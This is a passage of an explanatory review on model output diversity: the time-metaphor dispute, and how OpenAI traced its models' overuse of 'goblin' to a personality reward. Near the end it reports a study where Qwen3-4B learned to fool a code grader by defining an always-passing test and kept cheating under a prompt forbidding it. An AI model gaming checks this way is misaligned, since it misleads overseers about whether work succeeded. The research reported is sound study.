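Each embedding in this study contains 1,536 numbers, so a two-dimensional map must leave out most of the information. The map uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the points vary most, and plots only those. In Schaeffer and colleagues' new data, which cover time and 11 other topics, these two directions accounted for 25% to 41% of the variance. For the original models' metaphors about time, they accounted for only 18% to 19%.

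Such a map can mislead. Suppose 80% of answers compare time to a river and 2% compare it to each of ten other things, and all eleven groups are equally far apart. The first axis of the map accounts for 49% of the variance and the second for 6%. The first axis places the river at one end and all ten alternatives at a single point at the other. The second axis spreads the alternatives out to only about a third of their true distances, so ordinary differences in wording could blur them into one cluster, and the map would seem to show two ideas instead of eleven.

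However, the missing variance does not prove that there are many ideas, since text embeddings usually vary in many directions, partly because of wording. Among the 12 topics, the answers about time were the most alike within each model, yet they varied in more directions than the answers on almost any other topic.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for clusters in the embeddings themselves, using three standard methods. The table shows how many clusters each method found among the metaphors about time.

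| Method | 750 new answers | 2,150 original answers | 750 drawn from the original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
| Density-based clustering | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Graph-based clustering | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

The cluster counts depend so heavily on the method and the sample that none of them reliably measures the number of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise that the methods found more than two clusters at nearly every setting they tried on the full sets. But in the smaller samples of original answers, two of the three methods gave results compatible with the two-cluster description. The researchers attribute this to the methods merging neighbouring groups.

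### Counting what time is compared to

For a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read both sets of answers and record what each answer compares time to.

| Comparison | New answers (750) | New answers with one metaphor (617) | Original answers (2,150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
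| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Effective number of comparisons | 6.23 | 1.86 | 7.11 |

In the first and last columns, an answer with several metaphors counts towards more than one comparison, which explains the gap between the effective numbers. Of the new answers, 132 were lists of alternatives, all from five of the 15 models. The figure of 6.23 includes every comparison on those lists, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared nowhere else. In the original data, one model's long brainstorming answers had a similar effect, and leaving that model out reduces the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

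The description of two main clusters is therefore wrong, because weavers are rare and no other comparison is nearly as common as the river. But correcting it makes the answers look more concentrated. Two equally common comparisons would have an effective number of 2, while the answers that use only one metaphor each have an effective number of 1.86. Two of these answers drawn at random make the same comparison about 73% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated and dispute only how the original paper describes the pattern.

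The labels seem reliable enough for this conclusion. A second instance of Claude Fable 5, which saw only the text, named a matching comparison for all 100 new answers it checked and for 96 of 100 original ones. Two instances of one model may make the same mistakes, but a comparison to a river is easy to recognise. In a different task with clear-cut answers, *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model's labels matched the final human labels for all 100 outputs checked. The effective number is less certain, because it would change if the labeller merged "ocean" and "tide" with "river".

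Time is also an unusually repetitive topic, so a single striking example about it can't show how concentrated answers are in general. In a separate exercise, Claude Fable 5 assigned one core idea to each of 100 answers per topic. The most common idea accounted for 72% of the answers about change and 68% of those about time, but only 23% of those about nature.

### A null comparison for similarity scores

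Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.11 between answers to different requests, and only about one pair in 2,000 exceeded Jiang and colleagues' threshold of 0.8. That makes the threshold look demanding, but those pairs have different subjects, vocabularies and formats. Any two sensible answers to the same request would be more alike, whether people or models wrote them.

A better null comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Their similarity shows how alike answers can be when they share only a request. Schaeffer and colleagues identified these pairs in two ways, using the original models' answers. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 labelled the core idea of 100 answers per request. For 50 requests, a clustering method grouped the answers, and the researchers treated each group as a different idea.

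| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs (original result with min-p) | – | 81% | 61.2% |

A similarity of 0.7 is therefore normal even for answers with different ideas, and scores above 0.8 are common. But the original pairs exceed 0.8 about three times as often as pairs with different labelled ideas and about twice as often as pairs from different clusters, so a shared request does not fully explain their similarity.

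We can estimate the remaining effect if we assume that 20% of pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8 and that every pair with the same idea does. For 61.2% of all pairs to exceed 0.8, the share with the same idea must then be (0.612 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 51%. Some pairs with the same idea fall below 0.8, so the true share would have to be higher. Using the 32% figure instead of 20% gives at least 43%. These estimates are rough because the null comparison covers only some of the original models and requests, and the 61.2% comes from a different sampling method.

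The labelled ideas are probably the better guide. For 34 of the 50 requests, the first clustering method gave an unusable result, so the researchers used another that always produced five groups. If nearly every answer to a request expressed the same idea, this method would still split them into five groups, so two river metaphors could count as different ideas. That would make the null comparison too high and the remaining effect too small.

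A shared style could also raise the similarity in the null comparison, since models wrote all the answers. If every model describes rivers and thieves in the same polished sentences, this test treats the resulting similarity as normal. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different requests were about as similar when one model wrote them (median 0.111) as when different models did (0.109). Style therefore adds almost nothing to similarity when the subject differs, but it might matter when the subject is the same.

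No similarity threshold would cleanly separate pairs of answers that share an idea from pairs that don't. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared one pair of each kind, the pair that shared an idea had the higher similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Eight models among the 50 closest answers

The finding that about eight models wrote the 50 most similar answers also needs a null comparison. Jiang and colleagues give the low end of the scale, which is a single model. For the other end, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how many models to expect if the 50 answers were drawn at random from all 1,250. Each model would have about a 12.5% chance of being absent, so the expected number is 25 × 0.875, or about 21.9.

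The observed figure is between the two extremes and closer to the lower one. It shows that different models sometimes write very similar answers, but it doesn't measure how often they share ideas. If one model repeated a single sentence 50 times, those would be the 50 closest answers and the count would be 1, even if every other model had used the same metaphor in different words. A useful null comparison would be the count for 25 varied human writers, each answering many times, but neither team has one.

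### People given the same task

People have long compared time to a river, so a model that does so in 85% of its answers might be reproducing a human habit. Jiang and colleagues collected many human ratings of the models' answers but no human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

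Studies of other tasks suggest that people's answers are more varied than models' answers. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to many language models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after the researchers controlled for response structure.

The closest match to the disputed example is a study of metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026). The researchers asked 644 people to write metaphors by completing sentences about experiences such as their most boring class. Some worked without AI, and the survey ended their session if they switched browser windows twice. The researchers then gave three language models a description of each participant and asked for metaphors from that person's point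 of view. Every set of simulated answers was less varied than every human set. The most varied simulated set, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 75.3% of the diversity of the answers from people who worked without AI.

Part of that gap could come from the task, since the participants had real classes to remember. Dong and Yakura also measured diversity with embeddings, which can exaggerate differences between people and models. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives an example in which two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because the wording differed. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

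Deng and colleagues therefore compared ideas by their content. They asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each, and excluded people who had spent much of the survey on other screens. A language model then sorted every idea by its field, the need it met and the form of the product, which allowed 810 combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o's covered 89. This gap was substantial, though an embedding measure made it look two to three times as large.

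The difference arose between sessions. Within a single session, people and GPT-4o added new categories at almost the same rate. A user who asks for ten ideas might therefore notice nothing unusual, even though many users asking separately would receive overlapping lists.

The gap appears to be larger for a newer model. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 of the 28 individual categories on average, while those from ten sessions of GPT-4o covered 8.7 and those from ten sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, one for each way of sorting them, so GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas were close to identical by this measure.

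Counting content can still mislead if it measures variety within answers instead of between them, because answers that each cover many themes may all cover the same ones. In a survey about drones, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that the typical answer from a language model mentioned four themes, while the typical human answer mentioned one. Yet the models' answers were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the human answers.

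### Prompting as a test of available alternatives

The remedy depends on whether a model lacks alternatives or rarely uses them. A different prompt may be enough if the model can produce other metaphors, but if it can't, only changing the model will help.

Jiang and colleagues based their conclusion about training on the failure of min-p, a sampling method. Schaeffer and two co-authors had previously reanalysed the human ratings collected by min-p's developers and found no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling. The failure of one ineffective sampling method would be little evidence about whether changing prompts helps. But Jiang and colleagues wanted a solution that required no effort from users, and rewording a request takes effort unless the company adds the instructions itself.

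Schaeffer and colleagues tested five other ways of asking for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective was to tell the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With this prompt, the effective number of directions in which the embeddings varied rose from 43.7 to 120.2, although the answers became shorter.

The evidence for new ideas is weaker. Among answers that the labeller could assign to an idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to 34%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, but the increase was not statistically significant. This count left out any idea that appeared in fewer than ten of the 100 sampled answers, so it could never exceed ten, even if a prompt produced dozens of rare metaphors. The share of answers without an assigned idea rose from 20% to about 40%, which could reflect either rare ideas or answers that were hard to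 interpret.

*NoveltyBench* (2025) offers a way to count rare answers without a list of categories. Its developers asked people whether pairs of answers were effectively the same, trained a classifier on 1,000 of these judgements, and used it to group a model's answers into distinct kinds. The classifier agreed with people on 79 of 100 new pairs. A few errors can split one kind into several, so the method is more useful for comparing models than for counting kinds exactly. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, asking for novelty had only a marginal effect on this benchmark.

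Deng and colleagues' experiment gives stronger evidence that the model can produce alternatives. When they assigned each GPT-4o session a different ordinary persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the number of combinations rose from 89 to 208, the same number as for people. Personas based on famous fitness entrepreneurs raised it to only 164. When they combined ordinary personas with an instruction to draft short titles and revise them to be more different, the model produced more combinations than people did.

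Part of the variety under this remedy comes from the prompts, which differ in every session. The remedy shows that the model can produce the missing ideas, but not that it would do so for users who all type the same request. Dong and Yakura's personas, which were based on real participants, did not close the gap for metaphors. The tasks, personas and measures all differed, so it is unclear which explains the conflict.

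Neither side has shown which remedy works best. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether their prompts preserved answer quality, and Jiang and colleagues did not test a change in training. Skobelev and colleagues moved models towards human variety by fine-tuning them, which suggests that training can help too.

### Designing the missing comparison

An experiment to settle the dispute over metaphors would need matched human answers and a count of their content:

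1. Ask people for one metaphor about time each, under conditions that make it hard to use AI. Give models the same instruction in separate sessions.
2. Mix the answers and have people who don't know the source record what each one compares time to.
3. Compare the share of the most common comparison and the effective number of comparisons, using the same number of answers from people and from each model.
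4. Calculate the similarity between human answers to the same request, and use it as the null comparison for the models' similarity scores.

The first step is to request a single metaphor because lists can inflate the effective number, as they did in Schaeffer and colleagues' data. The third step is to treat each model separately because a pool of 15 models could look varied even if each model always repeated its own answer.

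A small experiment could detect a big difference. With 100 human answers, the margin of error on the share who chose a river would be at most about 10 percentage points. If 85% of people also chose a river, the models would be matching a human tendency, but if only 40% did, the models would be exaggerating it, even though a river was already the most popular human answer.

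## How OpenAI traced its models' goblins by counting words

A company that runs a chatbot can compare its models' answers with those of earlier releases and across different groups of users. Outside researchers usually lack the data to do this. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how the company used both comparisons to investigate why its models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors.

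### Two words on a checklist

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but did not consider the increases especially alarming at the time.

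A rise of 175% multiplies a frequency by 2.75, but OpenAI does not give the starting frequency. Almost nobody would notice a rise from one response in a million to 2.75 in a million, but regular users would often see the word if it rose from one in a hundred to 2.75 in a hundred. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that by March 2026 some users were complaining of goblins in "almost every conversation", but the people who complain are probably those who see the word most. Bogdanovici's *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists absolute rates, confidence intervals and a breakdown by type of task among the missing figures.

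The percentages also depend on the previous release. If GPT-5 already overused "goblin", a comparison with GPT-5 understates the excess, and OpenAI acknowledges that the overuse may have started before GPT-5.1.

### Two thirds of the goblins in 2.5% of the responses

The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI counted the mentions by personality setting. Each setting adds a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt for the "Nerdy" setting described a mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

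The table applies these shares to an invented total of 300 mentions in a million responses.

| Setting | Responses | Goblin mentions | Mentions per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 25,000 | 200 | 80 |
| All others | 975,000 | 100 | 1.03 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 300 | 3 |

Nerdy's share of the mentions is about 27 times its share of the responses (66.7/2.5). Its rate of mentions is about 78 times the rate in all other settings combined (80/1.03). The first ratio is lower because it compares Nerdy's rate with the average for all responses, including Nerdy's. Neither ratio depends on the invented total.

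OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across the settings. That argument is fair, but it does not show that training was responsible. The Nerdy prompt itself asks for playful language, and people who choose that setting may talk more about fantasy games. Comparing settings within each topic would separate these explanations, and a subset scan could automatically search combinations of setting, topic and language.

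Because the mentions are concentrated in Nerdy responses, a change in how many people used that setting could explain part of the 175% rise after the launch of GPT-5.1. If nobody had used Nerdy before a launch and 2.5% of responses used it afterwards, then at the rates in the table, mentions would rise from 1.03 to 3 per 10,000 responses, or by about 190%, even if the model had not changed. OpenAI does not report how many people used Nerdy before and after the GPT-5.1 launch. Comparing the two releases within each setting would rule out this explanation.

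### Scores with and without the creatures

OpenAI suspected that the goblins came from training models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not, and looked at how each reward signal had scored them. For example, if answers with the creature words averaged 0.8 under some reward and answers without them averaged 0.7, the words would have an uplift of 0.1. If answers to different tasks were compared, the words could appear to raise scores only because tasks about folklore had both more goblins and higher scores.

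The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave answers that mentioned the creatures higher scores than answers that didn't.

A reward with no bias toward creatures would still favour them in about half of the datasets by chance, so 76.2% should be compared with 50%. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI does not give. The smallest number consistent with 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16 of them. An unbiased reward would favour creatures in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time, but if OpenAI had audited ten such rewards, the chance of at least one doing so would be about one in eight. With 210 datasets, chance would not be a plausible explanation. OpenAI also does not give the average size of the uplift, which could be trivial even if the reward favours creatures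 in most datasets.

Another weakness of the comparison is that an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so the reward may have favoured the tone rather than the word. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) controls for this kind of problem more strictly. It edits a response to strengthen one feature without changing the other meaningful features, then compares a preference model's judgments with people's. OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with "glitch" in otherwise identical answers and scored both versions.

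The difference hardly matters for explaining the increase, because reinforcement learning makes whatever tends to accompany high scores more common. It matters more for the remedy. If the reward favours playfulness in general, filtering out goblins doesn't change that, and Bogdanovici expects another stylistic marker to replace them. Similarly, when Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the favourite names for characters, other names replaced them, although the replacements were generally less dominant.

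An auditor does not have to suspect a particular word in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores and filters them by testing altered responses. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six features that one reward model might wrongly reward, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

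The Nerdy reward explained why goblins came up so often in the Nerdy setting, but a third of the mentions came from other settings. OpenAI therefore tracked the rate of mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt quadrupled from 20 to 80 per 10,000 responses, mentions without it might have risen from 0.25 to 1.

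Because the reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without it. Transfer would produce parallel growth, but so could another influence on both conditions, such as a second reward that slightly favoured creatures. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on two small open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned the models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using one system prompt at a time, and then tested them under other prompts. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. After training under a prompt called Playful Mentor, the rate in one experiment was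 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

They explain the difference by how close each prompt is to the model's default behaviour, which they measured by comparing the model's internal activity under the two prompts before training. Across four habits and 15 prompts, the farther a prompt was from the default, the narrower the spread tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

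The Playful Mentor result and OpenAI's account can both be right, although they seem to conflict because Nerdy was also a distinctive, playful persona. A gap in percentage points can hide a large relative change. If a model mentioned goblins in 62% of answers under one prompt and 0.8% under the rest, the gap would be about 61 points, and the ratio would be about 78, as in ChatGPT. The 0.8% could still be many times the earlier rate.

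Zhao and colleagues used examples to teach the goblin habit, whereas OpenAI's model learned it from rewards. Their experiment on cheating is closer to OpenAI's case because it also used rewards. They rewarded Qwen3-4B for solving programming problems, but the model could fool the grader by defining a test that always passed. After training, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. A rewarded habit can therefore spread to conditions where nobody rewarded it, though a metaphor may not spread in the same way as cheating on code.

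OpenAI also describes a second route, in which the model is trained on its own outputs. A reward for playful style raises the frequency of a word that often accompanies it. When developers then use some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the word even more often. This route does not depend on the Nerdy prompt, and it can carry a habit from one release to the next. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, but it gives no count, so how much this loop contributed is unknown.

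### The fixes and the return in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026. At the rates in the table, that alone would cut mentions by about two thirds if former Nerdy users received answers like everyone else's. OpenAI's chart shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, but it never had a Nerdy setting, so the setting's popularity cannot explain the increase. The old reward and the reused examples could each explain it, and OpenAI does not separate their effects.

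When employees noticed the goblins while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the system prompt. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, is never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". It appears twice in the prompt, which is more than 3,500 words long, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026).

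Critics focused on this instruction. In eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT*, Andy Berman, chief executive of Runlayer, objects that the habit leaked across every personality, yet the fix was to tell the model not to talk about goblins. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a LessWrong essay, makes the same complaint. The criticism is right about GPT-5.5, where the instruction hid the habit without removing it, but it leaves out the changes to the reward and the data, which OpenAI intended for later models.

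A small outside test shows how much the result depends on the request. *Goblin mode 24 hours later* gave five models a task with a one-word answer, ten times each. GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.4 three times, while GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 never did. With the Codex system prompt, none of the five did. The test does not contradict OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often in actual use, because ten attempts without a goblin are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, and one-word answers are a poor measure of how often a model uses goblin metaphors in long responses.

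It is harder to tell whether the deeper fixes worked. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. OpenAI's September note on stock terminology and awkward phrasing in two GPT-6 models gave selected examples rather than rates.

### Frogs and other legitimate creatures

After finding that its models overused "goblin", OpenAI searched for related words and identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as further tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A word like "frog" can have a high count because users ask about frogs.

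Wu and colleagues therefore propose reporting both the share of responses that contain an expression and the share in which at least one use is unnecessary or inappropriate. For example, if "frog" appears in 100 of 10,000 responses and "goblin" in 40, frogs are more common (1% compared with 0.4%). But if readers judge the word unwarranted in 5 of the frog responses and 36 of the goblin responses, unwarranted goblins are about seven times as common as unwarranted frogs. The second figure requires human judgement, so Wu and colleagues also recommend reporting how often the readers agree.

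### Comparing every word between releases

OpenAI checked "goblin" because one employee happened to have noticed it. A comparison of all words would not have needed that luck. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, developed a suitable method to study how chatbots had changed biomedical writing. Adapted to a chatbot's releases, it would work like this:

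1. For each word, calculate the share of responses that contain it, p, and the share expected from the trend in earlier releases, q.
2. Calculate the gap p − q, which reveals changes in common words, and the ratio p/q, which reveals changes in rare ones.
3. Discard words too rare to measure.
4. Make the same comparison between older releases, and set thresholds that few words exceeded then.
5. Read examples of the words that exceed the thresholds now.

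Kobak and colleagues analyzed 14 million abstracts and found that "delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as the trend predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected. They sorted the excess words by hand into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate". Nearly all the excess words were content words in the Covid years but style words in 2024.

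That sorting would have failed for "goblin", a noun that looks like a topic. An analyst who saw only the list might have attributed the increase to a new fantasy game, so the fifth step has to include the surrounding sentences.

Detecting changes in rare words also requires large samples. If "goblin" rose from 1 to 2.75 per 100,000 responses, the count in a million responses from each release would go from 10 to about 27. Kobak and colleagues compared about 26,600 words, and if all of them were that rare, chance alone would produce dozens of rises as large. With ten million responses from each release, the count would go from 100 to 275, which chance would almost never produce. A company can count that many responses from real use, but then changes in users and topics affect the result. Giving both releases the same prompts avoids this, though at that frequency the 1,000 prompts that Kempf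 and colleagues used would usually produce no responses containing "goblin".

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids sampling by using the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next fragment of text. It runs an older and a newer version of a model over the same ordinary text, records which fragments' scores have risen most at each position, and counts how often each fragment makes that list. If a rare word becomes 2.75 times as probable, its score rises by about 1 (ln 2.75), whether its probability started at one in a million or one in a thousand. In a model where other researchers had planted biases, a single pass found fragments related to more than a third of those biases. The method requires access to the scores and two versions that divide text into the same fragments, so it is more practical for developers than for outsiders.

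Human writing is becoming less useful as a reference for such comparisons. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed an excess of words associated with language models by the end of 2025. A chatbot's habit would look normal compared with recent texts if people had picked it up themselves or had used chatbots to write their papers.

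Many habits don't involve particular words. *The goblins are the paperclips* argues that OpenAI noticed the goblin habit only because it took the form of a single noun, and that most side effects of rewards will be harder to spot, such as a change in how often a model uses its tools. *UNMASK* (2026) gives this some support. It used odds ratios to search a set of human preference data for features linked to preferred or rejected answers, without a prior list of suspected biases. Most of the features it found were structural, such as the length of an answer or the number of items in a list, and counting how often each word appears would have missed them.
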